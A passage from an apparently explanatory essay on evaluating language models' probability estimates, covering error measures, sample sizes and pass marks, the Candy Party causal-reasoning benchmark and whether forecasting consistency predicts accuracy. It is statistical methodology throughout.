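|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.560 | 0.112 |
| RAE, dividing by the smaller | 4.00 | 0.22 | 4.00 | 0.13 |
| RAE, dividing by the larger | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Difference over average | 1.33 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| Log ratio | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.12 |
| Difference in log odds | 1.73 | 0.46 | 2.66 | 1.73 |
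| Profit against the market maker | 0.047 | 0.013 | 0.394 | 0.047 |
| Profit per unit staked | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.280 | 0.056 |
| Difference over expected noise | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The market-maker profit and the noise-scaled violation fall between absolute and relative error. Both are larger for the first pair than for the second, unlike AE, and larger for the third than for the first, unlike RAE. They also give the same result for an event and its complement. When the two estimates are close, the profit is about half the square of the noise-scaled violation (0.16² / 2 = 0.013 for the second pair), so the two measures rank small disagreements in nearly the same order. But averaging profits gives more weight to the largest disagreements than averaging violations does.

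Paleka and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if the profit reaches 0.01 or the noise-scaled violation exceeds 0.129. These limits are much more lenient for small probabilities than an RAE limit of 10%. The estimates 0.040 and 0.028 have an internal RAE of 0.30, but a profit of only 0.001 and a noise-scaled violation of about 0.05, so they pass both tests. Under the profit limit, any estimate from 0.005 to 0.070 is consistent with an estimate of 0.028. An evaluator who used that limit for X to Y in Candy Party would accept a model whose two estimates differed by a factor of two.

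### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Judging errors whose cost depends on the number of cases | Absolute error |
| Comparing accuracy on quantities of different sizes, none close to zero | External RAE |
| Judging probabilities that span several orders of magnitude | Log ratio, with a cap on extreme values |
| Comparing two small estimates when neither is the reference | Difference over average, or log ratio |
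| Giving an event and its complement the same score | Difference in log odds |
| Adding up violations of different probability rules | Profit against the market maker |
| Allowing for more chance variation near 0.5 than near 0 or 1 | Difference over expected noise |

For Candy Party, RAE is a reasonable choice. The true values are positive, the composed estimates are products, and a fixed tolerance limits the influence of extreme values because a pair with an RAE of 27 counts as one failure, just like a pair with an RAE of 0.2. Averages of RAE are harder to defend because they have no such limit. Reporting the absolute error as well would take no extra work and would let readers see whether a large RAE comes from a large error or a small denominator.

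### Why the two RAEs are not on one scale

Maasch and colleagues plot external RAE against internal RAE and draw the same 10% line on both axes. The two errors are on different scales, because external RAE has a fixed denominator, while the denominator of internal RAE changes with the model's direct estimate.

Suppose the true value is 0.028 and the composed estimate is exactly right.

| Direct estimate | External RAE of the direct estimate | Internal RAE |
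|---|---|---|
| 0.056 (double the truth) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.014 (half the truth) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Only the direct estimate is wrong, so it is equally far from the composed estimate and the truth. But the internal RAE is half the external one in the first row and twice as large in the second. When a model overestimates the direct quantity, the internal RAE is lower than the external one because the error enlarges the internal denominator.

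The mismatch shrinks near the tolerance but does not disappear. If the direct estimate is 10% too low and the composed estimate is 10% too high, both just pass the external check. Their internal RAE is 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%. If the errors are swapped, it is 0.2 / 1.1, or 18%.

If the evaluator knows the true value, she can divide by it in both checks. The internal error then never exceeds the sum of the two external errors, as with absolute errors. If she doesn't know the true value, she can compute only the internal error. She can still compare it with external errors from other problems by using a measure that needs no reference value.

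Potash measures both consistency and accuracy in log odds, so the two can be compared. The direct estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, differed on average by 0.08 from its composed estimates and by 0.34 from the truth. The composed estimates must therefore have been at least about 0.26 from the truth on average, so most of the error was common to both ways of asking.

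## Setting sample sizes and pass marks

Maasch and colleagues count an estimate as correct if its RAE is at most 0.1. A quantity passes if at least 90% of its 1,000 estimates are correct, and it is "near-valid" if at least 75% are. They apply the same 10% tolerance and 90% mark to internal consistency.

All three numbers are conventions. The researchers chose their 10% threshold before the analysis, so they could not have picked it to suit the results, but they don't explain why they chose it over 5% or 20%. They don't say when they chose the 75% mark, which mattered for GPT-4o because its reported figure with chain-of-thought prompting was 75.1%.

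In their earlier study, González and Nori resampled each model's responses 500 times. They reported how much of the resulting distribution lay within an adjustable distance of the true value, without setting a pass mark.

### What the 90% rule measures

If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, all 1,000 estimates of a quantity are identical because they reuse the same responses. Either all of them pass or none do, so the 90% and 75% marks give the same result.

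When a model's answers vary, the rule is much stricter for small quantities. Suppose each answer has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, and Xinyu's happiness decides Yasmin's in 28 of the 1,000 contexts. Each estimate for X to Y uses 2,000 answers, so about four are wrong. On average, two raise the estimate by 0.001 each and two lower it by the same amount. The tolerance allows a net error of only two answers, and about 80% of the estimates would meet it, so the model would be near-valid but not valid. For C to D, where the PNS is about 0.6, the tolerance allows a net error of about 60 answers, and the same model would pass easily.

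### Noise from the draw of contexts

A perfect reasoner's estimated PNS still varies with the draw of contexts. If the true value is *p*, the standard error over *n* independent contexts is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], and dividing by *p* gives

relative standard error = √[(1 − *p*) / (*np*)]

When independent estimates are multiplied, the squares of their relative standard errors approximately add up. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so for a 95% chance of landing within 10% of it, the evaluator needs

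*n* = (1.96 / 0.1)² × (1 − *p*) / *p* ≈ 384 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The table applies these formulas to Candy Party, assuming a 60% chance that a guest gets too few candies.

| Quantity | True value | Relative standard error with 1,000 contexts | Chance of landing within 10% | Contexts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to D | 0.600 | 2.6% | over 99% | 260 |
| X to C, or D to Y | 0.216 | 6.0% | 90% | 1,400 |
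| X to D, or C to Y | 0.130 | 8.2% | 78% | 2,600 |
| X to Y, direct | 0.028 | 19% | 37% | 13,300 |
| X to Y, composed of three stages | 0.028 | 9% | 74% | 3,000 per stage |

The composed estimate is more precise than the direct one because the event at each of its stages is fairly common, whereas the direct estimate depends on about 28 contexts out of 1,000. The composed estimate uses three sets of contexts, but a direct estimate from the same total of 3,000 would still have a relative standard error of 11%.

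If the true values came from theory and each pair had its own contexts, a perfect reasoner would have only an 18% chance of getting all six direct estimates within 10%, yet o1 got all six. This is less surprising if the chance of too few candies was 70%, which would raise the 18% to about 52%, or if the researchers calculated the true values from the contexts in the prompts.

### How often a perfect reasoner looks inconsistent

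The internal check compares two noisy estimates, whose errors are independent if each quantity is estimated in separate contexts. The relative standard error of the gap is then √(0.19² + 0.09²), or about 21%, which is more than twice the 10% tolerance. Even a perfect reasoner's direct and three-stage estimates would therefore differ by more than 10% in about 63% of experiments, and the evaluator would wrongly call the model inconsistent.

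The Candy Party study seems to have used separate contexts, since Maasch describes drawing 1,000 sets of candy counts for each quantity. On the web page for their CCR.GB benchmark, Maasch and colleagues warn that the PNS multiplies properly only in relatively large samples, and that the sample size needed depends on the causal structure. They give their own 1,000 contexts as an example, but this is too few for X to Y if the true value is 0.028.

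Using the same contexts for every pair raises the pass rate slightly, to about 46%, because a draw with unusually many decisive parties tends to raise both estimates. The rate stays well below 100% because the product of the three stages equals the direct share only if the guests' candy counts are exactly independent within the sample, which never quite happens in a random draw.

Calculating the true values from the contexts in the prompts removes this noise from the external check of direct estimates, but not from the internal check. An evaluator who knows the correct answers can still calculate the gap between them. If the correct answer is 0.031 directly and 0.027 by composition, a perfect reasoner has an internal RAE of 13%, so a model that gives the same two estimates has shown no inconsistency of its own.

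The easiest remedy is to avoid tiny true values. If candy counts are drawn evenly from 1 to 10, raising the threshold from seven candies to ten increases the chance of having too few to 90%. The PNS from X to Y becomes 0.48, and about 420 contexts are enough to estimate it within 10%. With 1,000 separate contexts per pair, a perfect reasoner would pass the internal check about 98% of the time. The higher threshold also changes the task, since fewer guests are happy because of their own candies and more answers depend on following the chain.

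### More contexts or more replicates

An evaluator with a fixed budget can ask about many contexts once or about fewer contexts several times. For a share of yes answers, more contexts are better. With *c* contexts and *r* replicates of each, the variance of the estimate is

variance between contexts / *c* + variance within contexts / (*cr*)

The budget fixes *cr*, the total number of responses, so the second term is the same however the evaluator divides them. The first term is smallest when *c* is as large as possible, which means one replicate per context.

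Using the same contexts for all pairs also reduces the number of responses needed. The question "Is Yasmin happy?" is the same for X to Y, C to Y and D to Y, so the evaluator asks it only once per context. The six pairs then require nine questions per context instead of twelve.

| Contexts for each pair | Replicates | Same contexts for all pairs? | Total responses | Perfect reasoner passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
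| 1,000 | 5 | no | 60,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 5 | yes | 45,000 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 1 | no | 60,000 | 72% |
| 6,667 | 1 | yes | 60,000 | 89% |

The last column gives the pass rate for the internal check on the three-stage path. Maasch and colleagues could have nearly doubled this rate with the same number of responses by replacing the replicates with new contexts.

If the aim is to measure repeatability, however, the evaluator also needs more replicates per prompt. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) analyzes the chance that a model's answer to a yes-or-no prompt differs from its most common answer to that prompt. Estimates of this chance from few replicates are too low. With one replicate, the estimate is always zero because a single answer cannot disagree with itself. Adding more prompts doesn't remove this bias.

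For *m* prompts and *n* replicates, Nowak proves that the expected squared error is at most

1/(8*m*) + 1/(π*n*) + 1/(2*mn*)

With a budget of *B* responses, this bound is smallest at *m* = √(π*B*/8) and *n* = √(8*B*/π). For 10,000 responses, that is about 63 prompts with 160 replicates each. The bound assumes the worst case, in which a model answers yes and no equally often, so a model whose answers rarely vary may need fewer replicates.

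Using that split to estimate a PNS would be a serious mistake, because we would expect Xinyu's happiness to determine Yasmin's in fewer than two of the 63 contexts. An evaluator who wants both measurements can ask about most contexts once and collect replicates for a small subset.

### Very rare events

Plain sampling becomes impractical when the probability is very small. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, studied the probability that a model, given the start of a passage from its training data, continues it almost word for word. The chance of seeing no such continuation in *M* samples is (1 − *p*)^*M*, which gives the number of samples needed to see at least one. Measuring the probability takes far more:

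| True probability | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit | Samples for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |

An estimate with a relative standard error of 10% has only about a 68% chance of being within 10% of the true value. To raise that chance to 95% when the true probability is 0.001, the evaluator would need about 384,000 samples.

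Llama 2 7B's true probability of closely reproducing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* was around 0.01. After 30 samples, the 95% confidence interval still ran from 0 to more than 0.10. Cooper and colleagues instead search for the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close enough to the original, which gives a lower bound on the true probability. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples and took about as much computation as 20 samples.

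Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, instead use the token probabilities that a model computes while generating each sample. They tested this on rare events together with importance sampling, a standard method that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Their addition reduced the variance by a median of 12%. Matching that reduction with importance sampling alone would have taken about 900,000 more generations.

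Both methods need token probabilities and suit events that are rare in a model's output. In Candy Party, the context is rare, and the evaluator controls it, so a simpler solution is available. For X to Y, a party matters only through which of the seven guests other than Xinyu get enough candies, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns. The evaluator can ask about every pattern and weight each answer by its pattern's probability, which makes a perfect reasoner's estimate exactly right. But the whole PNS of 0.028 comes from the one pattern in which all seven fall short, so the evaluator should ask about that pattern many times with different candy counts. Otherwise, a single wrong answer could reduce the estimate to zero.

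### Using a perfect reasoner to set the marks

An evaluator who knows the rules of a problem can simulate a perfect reasoner without querying a model at all:

1. Draw contexts exactly as in the planned experiment, with the same number per pair and the same sharing between pairs.
2. Fill in the correct answer to every question, calculate the estimates and run all the checks.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times with new contexts. Record how often the perfect reasoner fails each check and how often it fails at least one.
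4. Decide how often a perfect reasoner may fail, for example 5% of the time, and find the tolerance that achieves this.
5. If that tolerance is too loose to be useful, add contexts or change the problem, and start again.

For the original design, step 4 gives a tolerance of roughly 45% for the direct and three-stage estimates of X to Y. The standard-error formula gives only 40% because it leaves out the noise in the RAE's denominator.

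A tolerance of 45% catches only large inconsistencies. To see what a tolerance would miss, the evaluator can also simulate a flawed reasoner, such as one whose direct estimates are 30% too high, and record how often it passes. She can add the converter's error rate to both simulations.

Each check needs its own tolerance, because the noise depends on the quantity. The overall failure rate also matters, because a perfect reasoner with an independent 5% chance of failing each of twelve checks would fail at least one 46% of the time. The Candy Party checks are not independent because they share estimates, so step 3 counts failures across the whole set.

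If the true values are unknown, the evaluator can still approximate the noise in the internal check by simulation. She treats the model's estimates for the stages as the true values and sets the direct value equal to their product. The resulting tolerance depends on the accuracy of those estimates, so she should repeat the simulation with somewhat higher and lower values to see how much the tolerance changes.

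## What the two results mean together

If two estimates of the same quantity disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and their combined error is at least as large as the gap between them.

### The smallest error that explains a disagreement

Take two estimates, *a* and *b*, of a quantity with true value *q*. Suppose that *a* is the larger, that neither is negative and that *q* is above zero. Then at least one of them has an external RAE of at least

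(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

To prove this, compare *q* with the average of the two estimates, *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2:

1. If *q* is at least *m*, the smaller estimate is too low and its RAE is 1 − *b*/*q*. This is at least 1 − *b*/*m*, which equals (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*).
2. If *q* is at most *m*, the larger estimate is too high and its RAE is *a*/*q* − 1. This is at least *a*/*m* − 1, which is the same number.

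The evaluator can calculate this minimum without knowing *q*. In the earlier example with three paths, the direct estimate was 0.040 and the composed estimate through Celine was 0.025, so at least one had to be off by at least 0.015/0.065, or 23%. The true value was 0.028, so the direct estimate was 43% too high and the composed one about 10% too low. The larger error did exceed the minimum, but the evaluator could not have used the minimum to work out which estimate was worse. The error can also come from any source, including noise from sampling the contexts, so the model may not be the cause.

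A composed estimate is a product of several estimates, which makes it even harder to tell where the error is. The three-stage estimate in that example was also about 0.028, and the gap between it and the direct estimate implies that at least one of the two is off by at least 18%. But the comparison used four of the model's estimates. If the direct estimate were 9% too high and each of the three stage estimates 9% too low, that would explain the whole gap, and all four would be within a 10% tolerance.

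Agreement sets no such limit. Two estimates of 0.056 agree perfectly whether the truth is 0.056 or 0.028.

### How one tolerance gives conflicting verdicts

Two estimates that are each within 10% of the truth can have an internal RAE of up to 22%, or 18% if the direct estimate is the larger. With a 10% tolerance on both checks, an internal RAE above the relevant limit therefore proves that at least one estimate fails the external check. If the RAE is between 10% and that limit, the pair fails the internal check, but both estimates may pass the external one.

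An evaluator can remove the conflict in two ways. She can make the internal check more lenient by measuring the gap as (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*) and keeping the 10% tolerance. Every internal failure then means that at least one estimate is more than 10% from the truth. Or she can make the external check stricter by keeping the internal RAE and lowering the external tolerance to 4.7%, since two estimates that close to the truth never differ by more than 10%.

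Neither option helps if she checks only the quantities she asked about and not their products. If the direct estimate is 10% too low and each of the three stages is 10% too high, all four estimates pass, but the product of the stages is 33% too high and the internal RAE is 48%. Maasch and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing the compositions with the truth.

### Errors that pass every comparison

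An estimate's bias factor is its ratio to the true value. The true PNS values multiply along a path, so the estimates do too if and only if their bias factors do. Estimates that meet this condition pass the internal check, however large their errors are.

The simplest example is a model that doubles every estimate in which Xinyu is the cause. The true values below again assume a 60% chance that a guest gets too few candies.

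| Quantity | True value | Bias factor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to C | 0.216 | 2 | 0.432 |
| C to D | 0.600 | 1 | 0.600 |
| D to Y | 0.216 | 1 | 0.216 |
| X to D | 0.130 | 2 | 0.259 |
| C to Y | 0.130 | 1 | 0.130 |
| X to Y | 0.028 | 2 | 0.056 |

Half of the estimates are double the true probabilities. Each of the three compositions contains exactly one of these, so each comes to 0.056, the same as the direct estimate, and all three internal errors are still zero.

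Many other errors also pass every comparison. The estimates for the three stages (X to C, C to D and D to Y) can each be wrong by any factor that keeps them at or below 1, provided the other three estimates are the products of these. In a reduced graph with *n* nodes, *n* − 1 estimates are free in this way. With eleven nodes, that is 10 of the 55 estimates, so a larger graph restricts the errors more but never rules them out.

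A model could easily make errors of this kind by misreading the story. Suppose it takes "at least 7 candies" to mean "more than 7", and the counts are evenly spread from 1 to 10. Its answers are then all correct for a different party, where guests have a 70% chance of getting too few. It estimates 0.70 instead of 0.60 for C to D, and 0.082 instead of 0.028 for X to Y. All six estimates are wrong, but all three compositions still match. Or suppose it overlooks the rule that Ara's happiness makes Celine happy. Its estimates for X to C, X to D and X to Y are then all 67% too high, and all three compositions still match.

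Random errors, like the mislabeled replies discussed earlier, have the opposite effect. If 10% of a model's answers flip at random, the two-stage and three-stage compositions fall 20% and 36% below the direct estimate, respectively. This model fails the internal check, although its errors are smaller than those of the model that misread the threshold.

Maasch and colleagues call a consistent but inaccurate model "consistently biased", such as one whose direct estimate and compositions are all twice the true value. A model whose estimates were all too high by the same factor would fail the consistency check. If all six estimates were 1.5 times their true values, the compositions would be 2.25 or 3.4 times the true value.

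An evaluator who knows the true probabilities only for the short stages can use the two checks together to assess the direct estimate. If the three stages are accurate and the compositions match the direct estimate, the direct estimate must be roughly accurate too. If each stage is within 3% of the truth and the internal RAE is at most 10%, the direct estimate is at most 17% too low or 21% too high.

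### The four verdicts

Maasch and colleagues sort models into four groups by whether they pass each check, using "valid" to mean externally accurate. They illustrate the groups with the rule that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. The number in their example is 12, so the correct answer to both questions in the table is yes. The last column, which is not theirs, shows pairs of probability estimates that would pass or fail the same checks if the true probability were 0.100 and the tolerance were 10%.

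| Verdict | Is 12 divisible by 2 and 3? | Is 12 divisible by 6? | Direct and composed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid-consistent | yes | yes | 0.100 and 0.105 |
| Valid-inconsistent | impossible | impossible | 0.092 and 0.108 |
| Invalid-consistent | no | no | 0.200 and 0.205 |
| Invalid-inconsistent | no | yes | 0.100 and 0.200 |

As in the path example, only a tolerance makes the valid-inconsistent verdict possible, because two answers that both equal the truth equal each other.

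Maasch and colleagues explain the last row by saying that the implication from false to true is incorrect. That implication holds in standard logic, because a rule of the form "if A then B" doesn't restrict cases where A is false. The answers in the last row conflict only because every number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 2 and 3, so the rule works in both directions. The internal check always needs a two-way rule like this because it requires the two quantities to be equal.

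For yes-or-no answers, the invalid-consistent verdict is also less meaningful than the example suggests. Each question has only one wrong answer, so a model that gets both questions wrong is automatically consistent. But wrong probability estimates can take many values, so if two of them match closely, they probably share a cause, such as a misread rule.

### The results from Candy Party

Maasch and colleagues presented their results in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The seven models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them with stronger ones. The last column gives the share of the 1,000 direct estimates for X to Y that were within 10% of the true value.

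| Model | Prompt | Verdict | Direct X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | with and without worked examples | valid-consistent | at least 90% |
| GPT-4o | with worked examples | near valid-inconsistent | 0% |
| GPT-4o | without | invalid-inconsistent | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, and a version trained for mathematics | with and without | invalid-inconsistent | 0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | without | invalid-inconsistent | 0% |

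No model was invalid-consistent. Without worked examples, GPT-4o, Phi-3-Mini, Llama 2 and Llama 3 had at most 3% of their estimates within tolerance for any quantity. Adding worked examples changed GPT-4o's results the most.

Larger models and newer versions of Llama did not always have smaller errors. For the direct X-to-Y estimate alone, however, the average error fell with each Llama version. The 0% scores do not reflect this progress because no version came within 10%.

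In 2024, González and Nori asked whether later models would match the true probabilities on problems other than divisibility, the only one where GPT-4 had succeeded. On Candy Party, o1 did, although for the PNS rather than the two related probabilities they had measured. But o1's verdict describes only the estimates, and wrong answers can cancel within an estimate, which is why Hüyük and colleagues require correct conclusions in each context. A valid-consistent verdict is still stronger evidence than one accurate estimate, because wrong answers would have to cancel in several estimates at once to produce it by luck.

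### Whether GPT-4o was valid

GPT-4o's "near valid" label depends on which quantities are averaged. Maasch and colleagues report that 75.1% of its estimates were within tolerance when the prompt included worked examples, just above their 75% cutoff. They also report averages of over 77% for the five shorter quantities, over 95% for the three compositions, and 0% for X to Y. Averaging all nine gives about 75%, so the 75.1% is probably that average.

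But GPT-4o answered no questions about the compositions. The evaluator calculates them from the five shorter quantities, so including them counts the same replies twice. The average over the six quantities it did answer questions about is about 65%, which is below the mark.

The label also conflicts with the path example in the same paper, where a pair of answers is valid only if both match the truth. GPT-4o's direct estimate never matched the truth, so by that standard the model was invalid-inconsistent. The main results plot uses a different standard, placing each composition by its distance from the truth and from the direct estimate. Neither axis shows whether the direct estimate is accurate, so a model with perfect compositions and a badly wrong direct estimate appears as valid-inconsistent, while a model with a perfect direct estimate and badly wrong compositions appears as invalid-inconsistent.

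Oddly, GPT-4o's compositions were also more accurate than the quantities they came from. The compositions failed less than 5% of the time on average, while the parts failed about 23% of the time. If a composition were accurate only when all of its parts were, the parts could not have failed more often than the compositions. The errors must therefore have partly cancelled when the evaluator multiplied the parts.

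Noise could have produced the same pattern. If the true values came from theory, even a perfect reasoner's direct estimate would probably fall outside the 10% tolerance, while its shorter quantities would mostly fall within it. But GPT-4o's printed replies contain mistakes about X to Y, so noise is not the whole explanation.

### Where the reasoning failed

Maasch and colleagues read some of the replies and found several kinds of mistake. In the earlier examples, Llama 2 and GPT-4o handled numbers poorly, overlooked rules and drew conclusions that contradicted the preceding step. In other replies, the model stopped before reaching the start of the causal chain.

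Llama 3.1, for instance, was asked whether Daphne was happy when Xinyu had 10 candies, Celine had 6 and Daphne had 1. It concluded that neither of Daphne's conditions was met because Celine had fewer than seven candies. Celine was happy because of Xinyu, but the model never checked whether another guest made her happy.

GPT-4o made a similar mistake on a counterfactual question about the effect of X on Y. Xinyu had 10 candies, Becca had 8 and everyone else had fewer than 7, and the question asked whether Yasmin would be happy if Xinyu were unhappy. Becca still has enough candies to be happy, which makes Celine happy, then Daphne, and eventually Yasmin. GPT-4o worked backward from Yasmin to Daphne, asserted that Celine was unhappy without mentioning Becca, and answered no.

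If GPT-4o answered the factual question about that party correctly, this mistake made Xinyu's happiness look decisive and raised the estimate by 0.001. A few more such mistakes would make the model fail the check. In about 400 of 1,000 contexts, Xinyu has enough candies and the second question is about what would happen if she were unhappy. The right answer is yes in about 389 of those. If a model wrongly answers no in 1% of them, its estimate rises from 0.028 to 0.032, which is 14% too high. Wrongly answering no at the same rate on the equivalent questions for C to D would raise that estimate only from 0.600 to about 0.603. A model could therefore reason equally well about both pairs and fail the check only on the distant one.

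### Errors and distance

For most models, average RAE rose steadily with both the length of the shortest path and the number of guests in between. The exceptions were o1 and GPT-4o with worked examples. Maasch and colleagues suggest that errors build up along the chain and that models "lose the train of thought".

Both explanations fit the printed replies. But small true values also raise RAE, and in this graph they always come with more guests in between:

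| Pair | Guests in between | Arrows on the shortest path | True PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to D | 0 | 1 | 0.600 |
| X to C | 2 | 1 | 0.216 |
| D to Y | 2 | 2 | 0.216 |
| X to D | 3 | 2 | 0.130 |
| C to Y | 3 | 3 | 0.130 |
| X to Y | 6 | 4 | 0.028 |

With *m* guests in between, the true PNS is 0.6 to the power *m* + 1. Ranking the pairs from fewest guests to most therefore also ranks them from the largest true PNS to the smallest, whatever the chance of too few candies.

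An evaluator could separate the two by changing the thresholds, which the prompt template sets separately for each guest. With counts drawn evenly from 1 to 10, the PNS for X to Y is 0.48 when everyone needs ten candies, and the PNS for C to D is 0.50 when Daphne needs six. If a model's RAE were much higher for X to Y, a small true value could not be the reason.

### Whether consistency shows how a model is wrong

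Maasch and colleagues argue that the internal check shows both whether a model is wrong and how. Their main example is GPT-4o, which they compare to a student who passes a mathematics quiz mostly from memory and doesn't notice when two questions are equivalent. On this view, GPT-4o did well on nearby pairs because the story almost states the answers, and failed on X to Y because it had to combine several rules.

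The scores fit this account poorly. The story directly links only two of the five shorter pairs, X to C and C to D. The other three require a model to combine rules. Even if GPT-4o scored 100% on the two linked pairs, it would need about 62% on the other three to average 77%, so it could evidently combine rules much of the time.

The internal check was also unnecessary for finding this failure, because the external results already showed 0% for X to Y and much higher scores elsewhere. An evaluator who has all six estimates and their true values can calculate the internal errors from them, so those errors add no new information about the model.

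Internal consistency checks show how closely estimates agree with each other, which external RAEs alone do not. If two estimates of the same probability each have an RAE of 0.5, they may be equal, or one may be three times the other, because RAE ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low. Reporting that direction alongside each RAE would also show whether the estimates agree.

The argument is stronger for the invalid-consistent verdict. Maasch and colleagues point out that a model with equally biased estimates has still treated equivalent quantities as equal, and that grouping it with an inconsistent model would hide this. That slightly overstates what the model does in Candy Party, where the evaluator does the multiplying and the model never compares the quantities. A model that misreads "at least 7" would get the same credit. Still, the distinction helps an evaluator fix the errors.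 If the estimates have large errors but are consistent with each other, the evaluator should look for one misread rule or a confusing phrase in the prompt. If they are also inconsistent, the model is probably making different mistakes on different questions.

No model in the experiment was invalid-consistent, so this use remains untested on Candy Party. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far newer model, came closer to that pattern in Potash's results. On average, its direct and composed estimates were about four times closer to each other than the direct estimates were to the truth.

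### Newer models

Maasch and colleagues' page for the CCR.GB benchmark gives no results for models after o1, and no other group appears to have published any. The closest later work tests models on facts instead of probabilities. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) tested 17 models on questions that take more than one step. One of their illustrations is "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" A model answers the question directly, then in steps, by naming the President at the time and then his wife. The evaluator compares the two final answers.

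A model is inconsistent if it answers Eleanor Roosevelt when asked directly, but Harry Truman and then Bess Truman when asked in steps. If it wrongly identifies Franklin Roosevelt as still being President, it will answer Eleanor Roosevelt both times and pass the consistency check. This is the same weakness as in Candy Party, except that the error there is a misread rule and here it is a wrong fact.

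Asking the same question repeatedly would not expose the false belief either. Bottman and colleagues note that a confidently wrong model's answers vary as little as those of a confidently correct one. GPT-4o made this kind of error when it overlooked Fox at the candy party, and the error persisted across several replicates.

Maasch and colleagues recommend larger causal graphs for the next generation of reasoning models. The eight-guest party is probably too easy to distinguish between current models, because o1 passed it. But if an evaluator adds guests and leaves the threshold at seven candies, the true values soon become too small to estimate. With eleven guests between cause and effect, the PNS would be about 0.002, meaning that the cause would decide the outcome in about two of every thousand parties. A threshold of ten candies would raise the PNS to 0.28.

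## Whether consistency predicts accuracy

An evaluator can't yet score a model's forecasts for 2028, but she can check today whether they agree with each other. A large disagreement proves that at least one forecast is wrong. Whether agreement is a sign of accuracy is an empirical question, and it has three versions:

- **Across models:** are more consistent models also more accurate?
- **Across questions:** are a single model's less consistent answers also its less accurate ones?
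- **Under intervention:** does making a model more consistent make it more accurate?

Consistency may predict accuracy across models because stronger models are better at both, even if making one model more consistent doesn't make it more accurate.

### Comparing forecasters

Paleka and colleagues, whose market-maker profit and noise-scaled violation measures appeared earlier, ran the first large test across models in 2024 of whether consistency predicts accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities won't generally score zero. If events have a 70% chance of happening,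 forecasting 70% scores 0.21 on average.

The researchers started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o then wrote linked questions by negating or paraphrasing single questions and by joining pairs with "and", "or" or "given that". To avoid pairing unrelated questions, such as one about SpaceX's value and one about Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated the candidates for relevance and the researchers kept the highest-rated. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation. This left 500 sets for each of ten checks.

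The forecasters were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because such inaccurate forecasters would have inflated the correlation. The table shows how strongly the forecasters' average noise-scaled violations correlated with their Brier scores. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows whether a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass.

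| What must hold | Market questions | News questions | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.87 | 0.69 | no |
| The same with three events | 0.71 | 0.69 | no |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.67 | 0.77 | no |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.72 | 0.71 | yes |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.52 | 0.30 | yes |
| Paraphrases have equal probabilities | 0.61 | 0.24 | yes |
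| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.77 | 0.06 | yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.25 | 0.06 | yes |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.67 | −0.13 | yes |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.24 | −0.31 | yes |
| **All ten checks combined** | 0.85 | 0.66 | no |

On the news questions, the three checks that a constant 50% would fail all have correlations with accuracy of about 0.7 or higher. Of the other seven, only the check on the limits for "A and B" comes close. This is likely because hedging toward 50% makes a forecaster look consistent on most checks without making it accurate. Similarly, a pull toward 0.5 cancelled out in one of Zhu and Griffiths's sums but showed up in another.

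The combined score also predicted accuracy better than general ability did. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. Combined inconsistency, when measured by market-maker profit instead, had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the same Brier scores.

These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, some of which are the same model with a different prompt. With twelve independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.66 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.89. The highest figures are also the best of 40, covering ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was limited and that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. They also released 3,000 linked sets about events that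 resolve by 2028, so nobody yet knows whether the correlation holds for distant events.

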